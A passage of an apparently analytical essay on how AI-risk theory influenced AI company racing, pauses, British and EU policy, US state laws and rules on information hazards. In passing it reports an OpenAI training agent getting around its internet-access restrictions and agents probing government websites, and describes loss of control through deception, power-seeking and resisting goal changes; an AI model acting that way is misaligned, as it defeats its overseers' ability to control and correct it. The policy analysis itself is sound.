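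"Racing to the Precipice" recommends that rivals build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge. In its model, extra teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. OpenAI's founders did more or less the opposite in 2015, adding a team because they distrusted the leading one. Musk's messages about DeepMind suggest an enmity near 1, the level at which a team in the model considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

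They could have answered that the model assumes all teams are equally careful by nature, know the true chance of disaster, and differ only in capability. If Google had underestimated the danger, a more cautious competitor might have made the outcome safer even though it made the race closer. Musk later said in an interview that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. But people who want to build something important can usually find a reason to distrust those already building it, and Musk and Page had fallen out by the time of the interview.

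### Promises to help, pause or slow down

OpenAI's 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", such a promise reduces the number of competing teams by one and brings enmity towards the leader close to zero. The promise's weakness is that OpenAI decides which projects qualify. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's Hassabis might become a dictator, so they would have been unlikely to choose to help DeepMind.

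Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the 2013 paper's formula, in which a leader with a small lead can take few precautions. The resemblance doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic had the paper in mind, because any business can see that pausing is less risky for a company when no competitor is close behind.

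Under the new rule, Anthropic is least likely to pause when the race is close, which is when the danger is greatest according to the model. The company's defenders can argue that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful competitor. That may be true for any one company, but if every company reasons this way, none will pause.

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, lifted on 28 August. In September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported a much broader halt that also covered testing and other uses of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also shelved the planned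 October release of a new model, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal.

The racing model can't represent these pauses, because its teams choose their safety level once, and then the AI either works or causes a disaster. Real companies have smaller accidents first and can learn from them. They also have customers, lawyers and regulators to worry about, so OpenAI might have paused even if its founders had never read Bostrom. The pauses still show that a leading company can stop for a while without a treaty, at least after a public embarrassment.

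On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse AI launch.

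Amodei's proposal is much closer to the 2013 advice of Armstrong and colleagues than OpenAI's founding was. In their model, no team will take more precautions alone than the race allows, but they noted that teams could agree to do so together. An agreement needs some way to catch cheats, and resident evaluators could provide one by confirming that rivals are taking precautions. But the model's finding about information suggests that if evaluators also reveal that a rival is just behind, they may tempt the leader to hurry. They would have to report on safety without revealing much about capability, which is hard when the same tests often measure both.

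Executives can easily agree until someone has to delay a product. Hassabis's own company helped create the AI industry, but in June 2026 he complained of a "race to the bottom" in it and asked for regulation fast enough to keep up, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

### Did the theory speed up AI?

Emails between Altman and Musk support the argument that the theory intensified the race to build superintelligence. They feared that a single company would control superhuman AI, so they founded OpenAI as a competitor. OpenAI competed with DeepMind for researchers, raised salaries and sought more and more money for computers. Anthropic later became a third contender. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might give its owner a lasting advantage. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to race, because coming second could mean losing everything. On this view,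 the theory increased both the number of teams and the enmity between them, two of the variables in the "Racing to the Precipice" model.

Legg partly foresaw the problem in his 2011 interview. He said that too few people were aware of the risks from AI, but that awareness could be "a double edged sword". He warned that by the time most researchers started to worry, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking, which could lead to an arms race.

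A counterargument is that companies were already competing for AI researchers. In February 2016 Brockman listed the pay that OpenAI had to compete with. Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, and another was earning $800,000 there. Facebook paid these sums because advances in neural networks had made AI valuable, not because of *Superintelligence*. Companies would have pursued AI for search, advertising and translation even without the book. Sutskever already worked at Google and would presumably have continued much the same research there.

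Readers of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, have argued about this in the comments. One said that many groups seemed to be near the cutting edge and the others would not slow down if OpenAI did, so it was better for at least one of them to care about alignment. Another conceded that OpenAI had "burned timeline", or used up time that people could have spent preparing, but did not think this had put everyone's lives at risk.

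The first reader's argument is a better defence of OpenAI today than of its founding. In 2015 Altman and Musk thought one organisation was far ahead, and fewer groups were at the cutting edge, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist. Altman was also certain that nobody could stop AI, but people might have been able to delay it. A few years' delay would have mattered a great deal to anyone who expected, as Legg did, that safety research would not be ready in time.

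The theory also affected how the companies behaved. A developer that has never heard of the danger has no reason to take precautions against it, however large its lead. Without Bostrom and Yudkowsky, there might have been fewer companies and more time, but probably no charter clause or scaling policy, and much less alignment research inside the leading firms. Whether the theory sped up or slowed down AI development is therefore too narrow a question, because in the model a disaster depends on how careful the winner is, not on when it wins. The theory seems to have made the founders both more careful and more determined to win.

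Early work on existential risk probably sped up the race between AI companies by a few months to a few years. There is strong evidence that it caused Altman and Musk to found OpenAI when they did, but weaker evidence that the company's founding brought powerful AI much closer, because that depends on what Google would have done without a competitor.

Google's internal records from 2015 to 2022 could largely settle how much OpenAI's founding sped up AI development. If they show that managers approved larger training runs or earlier releases because of OpenAI, the founders' fear of superintelligence sped up their rival as well. If Google's plans and budgets hardly changed, the effect was small. Interviews with OpenAI's first few dozen employees would also help, by showing how many entered the field because of the company's mission. Those people added more speed than researchers who would otherwise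 have done the same work at Google, whose move made little difference.

It is easier to test whether the theory made the companies more careful, because each pause gives new evidence. The model predicts that a company will take more precautions when it is well ahead than when a rival is close. If a company that worries about superintelligence delays an AI model while it is only narrowly ahead, and no accident, lawsuit or regulator has forced it to, its beliefs probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI's pauses of 2026 don't meet that standard because they followed public incidents.

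## From AI risk theory to summits, safety institutes and laws

Researchers from Bostrom's institute had been advising legislators about powerful AI for ten years by 2026, but no law required OpenAI to pause its training that year. Politicians mostly ignored existential risk from AI until 2023. Then they held summits, set up testing institutes and passed laws. Some of the wording in those laws comes from the theorists, but the disaster defined in American state laws is far smaller than human extinction.

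### Evidence to the British Parliament

Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016. MPs had asked other witnesses about the Terminator films, but he avoided apocalyptic scenarios. He told them that in surveys the average expert gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He advised them not to settle the long-term questions yet, but to write rules that would still work if AI became much more capable, since rules are hard to change later. The institute summarised his advice as a warning against assuming that AI has a clear upper limit.

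His institute also submitted joint written evidence with the Cambridge centre, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They asked for a "Warnock-Style" commission, modelled on the inquiry into IVF that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s. In October the Science and Technology Committee published its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The MPs thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations", but recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute to advise on ethics and on any limits that AI's progress might need.

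The University of Oxford claims that Cotton-Barratt's testimony informed this recommendation. The committee cited him and the joint submission, but it also cited Nesta, an innovation foundation. Nesta's chief executive had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission that February, three months before Cotton-Barratt testified. He modelled it on the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which was a permanent body, whereas Warnock's committee disbanded after writing its report. The standing commission that the MPs recommended looks more like Nesta's idea.

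The government replied on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). Two academics leading a project on data governance welcomed its "signal that it will draw on expertise" (British Academy, 2017). The commission at the Turing Institute was never set up.

Bostrom appeared before a House of Lords committee on AI on 10 October 2017. The chairman asked about the coming decade, and the UK Parliament transcript shows that Bostrom kept to that period. He discussed search engines, self-driving cars, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and did not mention extinction. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist sitting beside him, still remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative". Bostrom saw no need for a special policy on jobs lost to AI, and warned that Britain might lose its lead in research unless it spent money as Canada was doing.

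Oxford attributes two of the Lords' recommendations to this testimony and the institute's written evidence. The first was more funding for PhD places in AI. In the transcript, however, Michael Wooldridge, another Oxford professor, calls for more PhDs, while Bostrom talks about keeping senior academics from leaving for industry. The second recommendation, that researchers applying for grants should show they had considered how others might misuse their work, is closer to the institute's concerns. Its staff had just co-written a report on malicious uses of AI, which the University of Cambridge says the Lords cited.

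The UK government replied to the Lords committee's report in June 2018 (UK Parliament, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). It offered an industrial master's programme and more technical staff for the competition authority, Computer Weekly reported. Three new bodies, the Office for AI, the AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, would consult the Law Commission about liability for AI's mistakes, according to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*. None of these measures required ministers to know about superintelligence.

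Martin Rees chaired a joint meeting of two all-party parliamentary groups where Bostrom could discuss how to "make AI safe for humans", according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. By the end of 2018 the researchers had met a good number of politicians, but British AI policy was about skills, data and competition.

### The AI governance agenda

The institute had meanwhile begun to train people who would later work in governments. In 2017 it launched an AI governance programme under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Sandberg writes that with Dafoe's research agenda the following year, "the field had a name, a plan, and a home".

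In "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" (2018), Dafoe asked how humanity could best manage the transition to advanced AI. He divided the research into what AI might be able to do and how soon, how companies and states would compete over it, and what institutions people would want if they could design them freely. Political scientists could not test a superintelligence, but the agenda gave them questions related to Bostrom's worry that they could study, such as whether rivals can verify an arms agreement, or why the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed to put atomic energy under international control.

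The programme left Oxford in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, and several of its people took jobs at AI companies or in the British government. Dafoe went to DeepMind. Miles Brundage had already gone to OpenAI to work on policy. Jade Leung, an early member of the group, also went to OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI institute and, in 2025, the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Markus Anderljung worked in the Cabinet Office before returning to GovAI.

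These careers show how the ideas could have reached governments, but they don't prove that the ideas changed any decision. Governments that suddenly needed experts on advanced AI had few other people to hire.

The words that officials adopted are better evidence. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published "Frontier AI Regulation". They used "frontier AI" for highly capable models whose abilities might threaten public safety, and proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and perhaps licences. That September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and California later put "frontier" in the title of a law. But officials may have picked up the word from the companies, which founded a Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the paper.

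### The extinction statement and Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war.

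The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI. Because the statement was only one sentence, they could sign it without agreeing on how extinction would happen. It leaves out the other half of Bostrom's concept of existential risk, the loss of humanity's potential.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, is the clearest example of a politician acting on the argument. Six days before the extinction statement, he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office said they had discussed "existential threats". In June he announced a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the statement in full. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could completely lose control of the kind of AI "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'", but that people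 did not need to lose sleep over it.

Sunak also wanted Britain to look important in technology after Brexit, and ChatGPT had made AI a subject voters knew about. Either reason could explain why he held a summit on AI, but not why he made it about loss of control rather than jobs, copyright or biased software, which were at least as prominent in the news.

Ministers from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In their declaration, which the European Union also signed, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They did not mention extinction, but they did refer to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

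Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which tests models, often before release. Its founders recruited staff and advisers from alignment research. David Krueger, co-author of the 2020 agenda on AI and human survival, helped plan the taskforce's research. Geoffrey Irving, now head of Resolution, became the institute's chief scientist. The American government set up its own institute and put Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, in charge of its safety work.

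Both governments later removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A few days before the British change, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The British institute's tests changed less than its name did. In February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026), a minister told the Lords that it was testing models against "clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception" and had run more than 30 such tests in a couple of months. A government unfamiliar with the theory might well have tested whether models could help people make bombs and computer viruses. It would have been less likely to test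 whether a model deceives its testers, a behaviour that Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn gives reason to look for.

Britain set up an institute but has not passed an AI law. In 2024 another Lords committee warned that the largest AI companies might come to control their own regulation, but its chairman, Baroness Stowell, did not want the country to miss opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", DIGIT reported. In January 2025 the new Labour government agreed that Britain needed AI legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 22nd January 2026* (2026) records that Baroness Ritchie, from the government's side, asked about its promise to legislate on a technology that experts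 warned could cause extinction. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still lists no such bill.

### Loss of control in European law

Influence is easier to trace in European law because its drafts are public. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for a program that chooses job applicants and almost none for a spam filter. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because people can use them for either task. The proposal also contains nothing about a model escaping control.

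The University of Cambridge claims that its researchers had "a significant influence" on the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which came before the proposal. The supporting evidence it lists is a copy of the advice they sent, which does not show that the advice influenced the White Paper.

EU governments began adding general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, while the Future of Life Institute was lobbying for this. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy, which had AI start-ups to protect, resisted these duties that November and preferred codes of conduct. Under the compromise negotiators reached in December, all makers of general-purpose models would have some duties, and makers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce "systemic risk".

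The Act defines systemic risk broadly, and includes serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Regulators presume that a model has the capabilities to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though its maker can argue otherwise.

Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of the Act, lists examples of such risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". These are the exact words of the Bletchley declaration, and the recital attributes the concern to "international approaches". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The alignment researchers' idea thus went from their papers to a summit in November 2023, and from there into the final text of a law that had contained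 nothing like it two and a half years earlier. Sandberg's history of the institute includes a photograph of Bostrom talking with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, but it dates from 2024, after the negotiators had made their deal, so it is much weaker evidence of influence than the copied phrase.

Recitals guide interpretation and create no duties. The duties are in the articles, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet them. Companies may refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply. The code requires signatories to examine four risks in every case:

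- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include deception, power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed, and they closely resemble Bostrom's 2012 list. Companies must also consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, which partly reflects his concern with permanence. These resemblances are probably not accidental, since Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code and Bengio chaired another.

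### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of very large models take precautions against "critical harm". The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement nine months earlier, and its political arm was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help draft and promote a bill. Without using the word "extinction", the bill defined critical harm as weapons that cause mass casualties, or cyberattacks and crimes by poorly supervised AI that cause mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage.

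OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models, and asked a group of academics for advice. The academics favoured making companies disclose more about their precautions. They also argued that governments don't have to wait for every harm to occur before acting, just as nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. Beckstead and Ord had told the British government much the same in 2014.

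Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. One of its sponsors was the Secure AI Project, whose chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute and then for the funders.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its authors agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The three texts set these thresholds:

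| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people | At least $1 billion |

For a risk to count as "catastrophic" under SB 53, a model must contribute materially to the harm, and all of the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and follow what they publish. They must also report dangerous incidents to the state, including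 when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test the developer designed to provoke it.

About eight billion people are alive, so a disaster that killed everyone would kill 160 million times as many people as one that killed 50. The gap is far wider if future generations are counted, as Sagan did. Many hurricanes cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

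Lawmakers had good reasons for setting a low death threshold. Nobody can enforce a law after human extinction, so a useful statute has to apply to events that regulators, courts and the companies they fine would survive. A low threshold also lets officials act on early and limited failures, which are probably the only kind they can learn from. Finally, lawmakers don't have to agree about humanity's potential, because a legislator who finds Bostrom's talk of trillions of future lives absurd can still vote to prevent an attack that kills 51 people.

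California's law counts extinction as a catastrophic risk, but puts it in the same category as much smaller disasters. Suppose a company has to choose between two precautions. One would remove a 10 percent chance of an attack that kills 60 people, which is six expected deaths. The other would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI system killing everyone, which is 800,000 expected deaths. Both dangers pass the law's threshold, and the law does not require the company to prefer the second precaution. The company may well choose the first, because it understands that danger better and would probably be held responsible if the attack happened.

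The single-incident requirement excludes more. Bostrom's whimpers and his permanent world dictatorship could come about slowly, through thousands of decisions that each harm nobody. If people gradually handed over their companies, armies and elections to AI systems, they might become unable to take them back, even though no single event had met the law's definition. European law handles this somewhat better because its definition sets no minimum number of deaths and includes harm to society as a whole. But it is also vaguer, and companies can dispute the meaning of "society as a whole" more easily than whether 50 people have died.

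### "Superintelligence" in official use

Legislators avoided mentioning human extinction, but politicians and companies adopted the term "superintelligence", its supposed cause. Meta named a research division Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In October of that year the Future of Life Institute published a "Statement on Superintelligence", which calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition, and lists extinction among the dangers. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and the Duke of Sussex.

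Members of the House of Lords then used the word "superintelligence" in much the same sense. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a debate by asking ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction". He feared they might have only about five years to do so, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). The question before the House quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Three weeks later Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, recommended a definition from Google DeepMind, whose researchers had ranked AI in five levels from the ability of an unskilled person upwards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). At the fifth level, AI outperforms every human, which is a slightly weaker requirement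 than Bostrom's that it do so by a wide margin.

American officials have used the term "superintelligence" more loosely. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

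On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

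One way to check whether "superintelligence" still has Bostrom's meaning is to replace it with "AI". The 2025 statement would then demand a ban on all AI, which was not its aim. The dialogue with China would stay the same, and the Chinese government in effect already says "AI" instead. The accord would also change very little, because auditors and board committees are ordinary means of supervising a company and would make sense for the models these companies already sell. Bostrom doubted that ordinary supervision could control a machine much cleverer than its supervisors. In Washington the word now seems to mean roughly "the most powerful AI", with a suggestion of national greatness.

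The word "superintelligence" may still matter. An official who runs the Super Intelligence Force will find it awkward to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as officials commonly did in 2016. But the word can also make a modest promise look like an answer to the original problem.

### ChatGPT, lobbying and the 2026 incidents

ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation for this activity, and it accounts for most of the timing. Experts had been giving Parliament evidence since 2016 with little result. Within a year of ChatGPT's release there was a summit, and an institute followed. Politicians who had used the program could imagine a much better one. But when ministers wanted to know what to do, the people with proposals ready were largely those who had been working on the problem for years. I can't find anything in ChatGPT itself that would have led officials to write about alignment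 with human intent.

Company lobbying could explain the content of the laws, but it better explains their weakness. Some critics thought that companies were exaggerating distant dangers to get rules that only rich firms could afford. The heads of the leading companies did sign the extinction statement, and their access to Sunak helped put loss of control on his agenda. But the companies' conduct over actual laws doesn't fit this theory so well. OpenAI lobbied to soften the European Act in 2022, Time magazine reported, and it opposed SB 1047. In 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than 100 million dollars that targeted Alex Bores, who helped write the RAISE Act. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies and spares small ones, whereas a rich firm trying to keep out competitors would want the reverse. The weakening is visible in California,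 which between SB 1047 and SB 53 gave up most of its power to make developers take particular precautions and settled for making them publish their own.

The AI incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, came too late to explain the European Act or the laws in California and New York, but they probably explain the timing of the White House accord. In mid-September Trump was still saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He signed the accord about two weeks later. In between, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused the training of its latest models.

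If Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written nothing, governments would probably still have regulated AI after ChatGPT. Europe was already working on discrimination and product safety, and security agencies would have worried about weapons and cyberattacks because such threats are already their concern. Loss of control is the risk that regulation would most likely have left out. Officials would have had to add it after the summer of 2026 anyway, so the theory may have brought it into European law about two years earlier, and into California's about ten months earlier.

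## Rules for publishing dangerous knowledge

California's SB 53 makes AI companies publish more about the dangers of their models, on the assumption that people are safer when they know more. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogued exceptions to that assumption and defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Biologists and AI researchers later used the phrase when deciding what to publish. But biologists had been restricting risky research since the 1970s, so the phrase's popularity doesn't prove that Bostrom changed their rules.

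### Bostrom's catalogue of harmful truths

Bostrom set aside lies and mistakes, since everyone knows they do harm, and classified true information first by how it reaches people. Suppose a bakery sells a very popular loaf. A rival could get the recipe (a data hazard), hear only that such a loaf is possible and work out the rest (an idea hazard), or notice which of a hundred published recipes the bakery uses (an attention hazard). Three less obvious routes are bad examples that people pick up habits from, actions that reveal things about the person who performs them, and vivid descriptions that stir feelings a dry one would not.

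He also classified information by the harm it does, and many of his examples are quite homely.

| Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Helping a rival | Another applicant knows more than you and gets the job |
| Damaging markets or social customs | Only sellers know which used cars are bad, so buyers offer low prices and owners of good cars stop selling |
| Causing errors | People who have just seen a high number on a wheel of fortune guess that Africa has more countries |
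| Spoiling something people value | Bostrom's grandfather drops hints about a football match that his father has avoided hearing about |
| Trouble with computer systems | A badly designed email program makes it easy to send a reply to everyone you know |
| Side effects of progress | Better medicine saves infants, and the population grows too fast |

Research on catastrophes can create attention hazards, where drawing attention to an idea increases risk even if the information is already public. For example, a government that constantly talks about one kind of attack shows its enemies which kind it fears. Bostrom admitted that research on existential risk might do more harm than good for this reason, though he hoped otherwise. Secrecy can also attract attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried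 to ban it.

Bostrom gave no rule for what to publish, because a list of possible harms doesn't establish how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He left policy for another paper and sketched two opposite responses. Universities could become less devoted to pursuing truth regardless of the harm and let outsiders help decide which research to hold back, since scholars are biased towards their own fields. Or they could stay committed to free inquiry while admitting that it sometimes does harm. He thought the best reason for this commitment might itself involve an information hazard. If people see scholars make convenient exceptions to the norm of truthfulness, the norm may collapse.

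### The unilateralist's curse

Scientists who agree that some findings are too dangerous to publish can still disagree about a particular one. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm" did so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use his story to illustrate the general problem that when many people can each act alone, one person's misjudgment can be enough to cause harm.

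Suppose *N* people have each discovered something that would do more harm than good if it came out. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that publication would help. The discovery stays private only if all of them judge correctly, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)ᴺ if their judgements are independent. The chance that somebody publishes is therefore

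1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each person has a 5 percent chance of misjudging, the chance of publication is 40 percent with ten people and 64 percent with twenty. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and in a large group that person has probably made a mistake. To reduce the risk for a group of twenty to 5 percent, each member would need to cut their chance of error to about 0.25 percent.

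The 64 percent figure depends on the assumption that the twenty people make their errors independently. If they all rely on the same misleading article, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication will be closer to 5 percent than to 64.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council. A journal that let any one of ten security reviewers stop a paper would reject too many harmless papers.

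"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity" to correct for the curse. When several people could each act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. She could discuss the evidence with the others, if that wouldn't reveal the secret. She could also discount her own estimate, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In one version of the paper's model, if only one person can act, she should go ahead if she estimates the value of acting at anything above zero. If four people can act, each should go ahead only if her estimate is at least as large as the typical error.

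People who can't do this kind of calculation could follow the law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, but few people would accept it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this deference as "comply in action, defy in thought".

The principle that Bostrom and colleagues propose would also have stopped some people who were right to act alone. Most officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War presumably thought it would be wrong, so Daniel Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had deferred to an imagined vote among those officials. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear the principle would have done any good in past cases. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, bases its case against them on this concession.

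"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. It also suggests that past scholars were far too deferential, so the curse helped by offsetting this, whereas science now rewards people for being first. This is plausible, but it means that someone must judge whether a field is too timid or too bold before applying the principle. The paper adds that Ellsberg might have won the vote if outsiders had taken part. That reconciles his case with the principle but weakens the principle somewhat, because a determined leaker can usually think of a group that would vote for the leak.

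### Three disputes in biology

Biologists had acted together to limit risky research before Bostrom and colleagues proposed their principle. In 1974 American microbiologists halted some genetic experiments until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. In the early 2000s a group of journals began screening papers for information that others might misuse. Bostrom and colleagues cite both cases as precedents.

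*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) brought Bostrom's idea into biotechnology. It quotes his definition and applies it to three disputes, but four of its five authors worked at his institute, so the paper is weak evidence of how far the idea had spread. Kevin Esvelt's *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) is better evidence, since he was a biologist at MIT. He used the term "information hazard" for an episode in which researchers described making a relative of smallpox and journalists then spelled out what this implied.

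The first dispute began in 2001, when Australian scientists who wanted to control mice published an account of a modified mouse virus that killed vaccinated animals. Some experts thought the scientists had given bioterrorists an idea, while others thought they had usefully warned that vaccines might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

In 2011 two laboratories changed a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the work. Both papers appeared in 2012, after a moratorium and long international talks. Critics feared that the papers would help someone make a dangerous flu strain. The scientists' supporters replied that health officials needed to know which changes to look for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors", because secrecy meant to stop a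 terrorist could also give a natural virus more time to spread unnoticed.

Secrecy did more obvious harm in the third dispute. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to stop. They withheld its genetic sequence until there was a treatment, which also kept most other researchers from looking for one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that existing antitoxins worked against it. The scientists had acted responsibly by the usual standard, but their caution delayed this discovery.

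Lewis and colleagues recommend thinking about possible hazards before an experiment starts, asking how much its results would help good and bad actors, and releasing those results in the way that gives bad actors the least advantage. They prefer intermediate options, such as checking who is asking for the information, to publishing everything or publishing nothing.

### American rules on risky research

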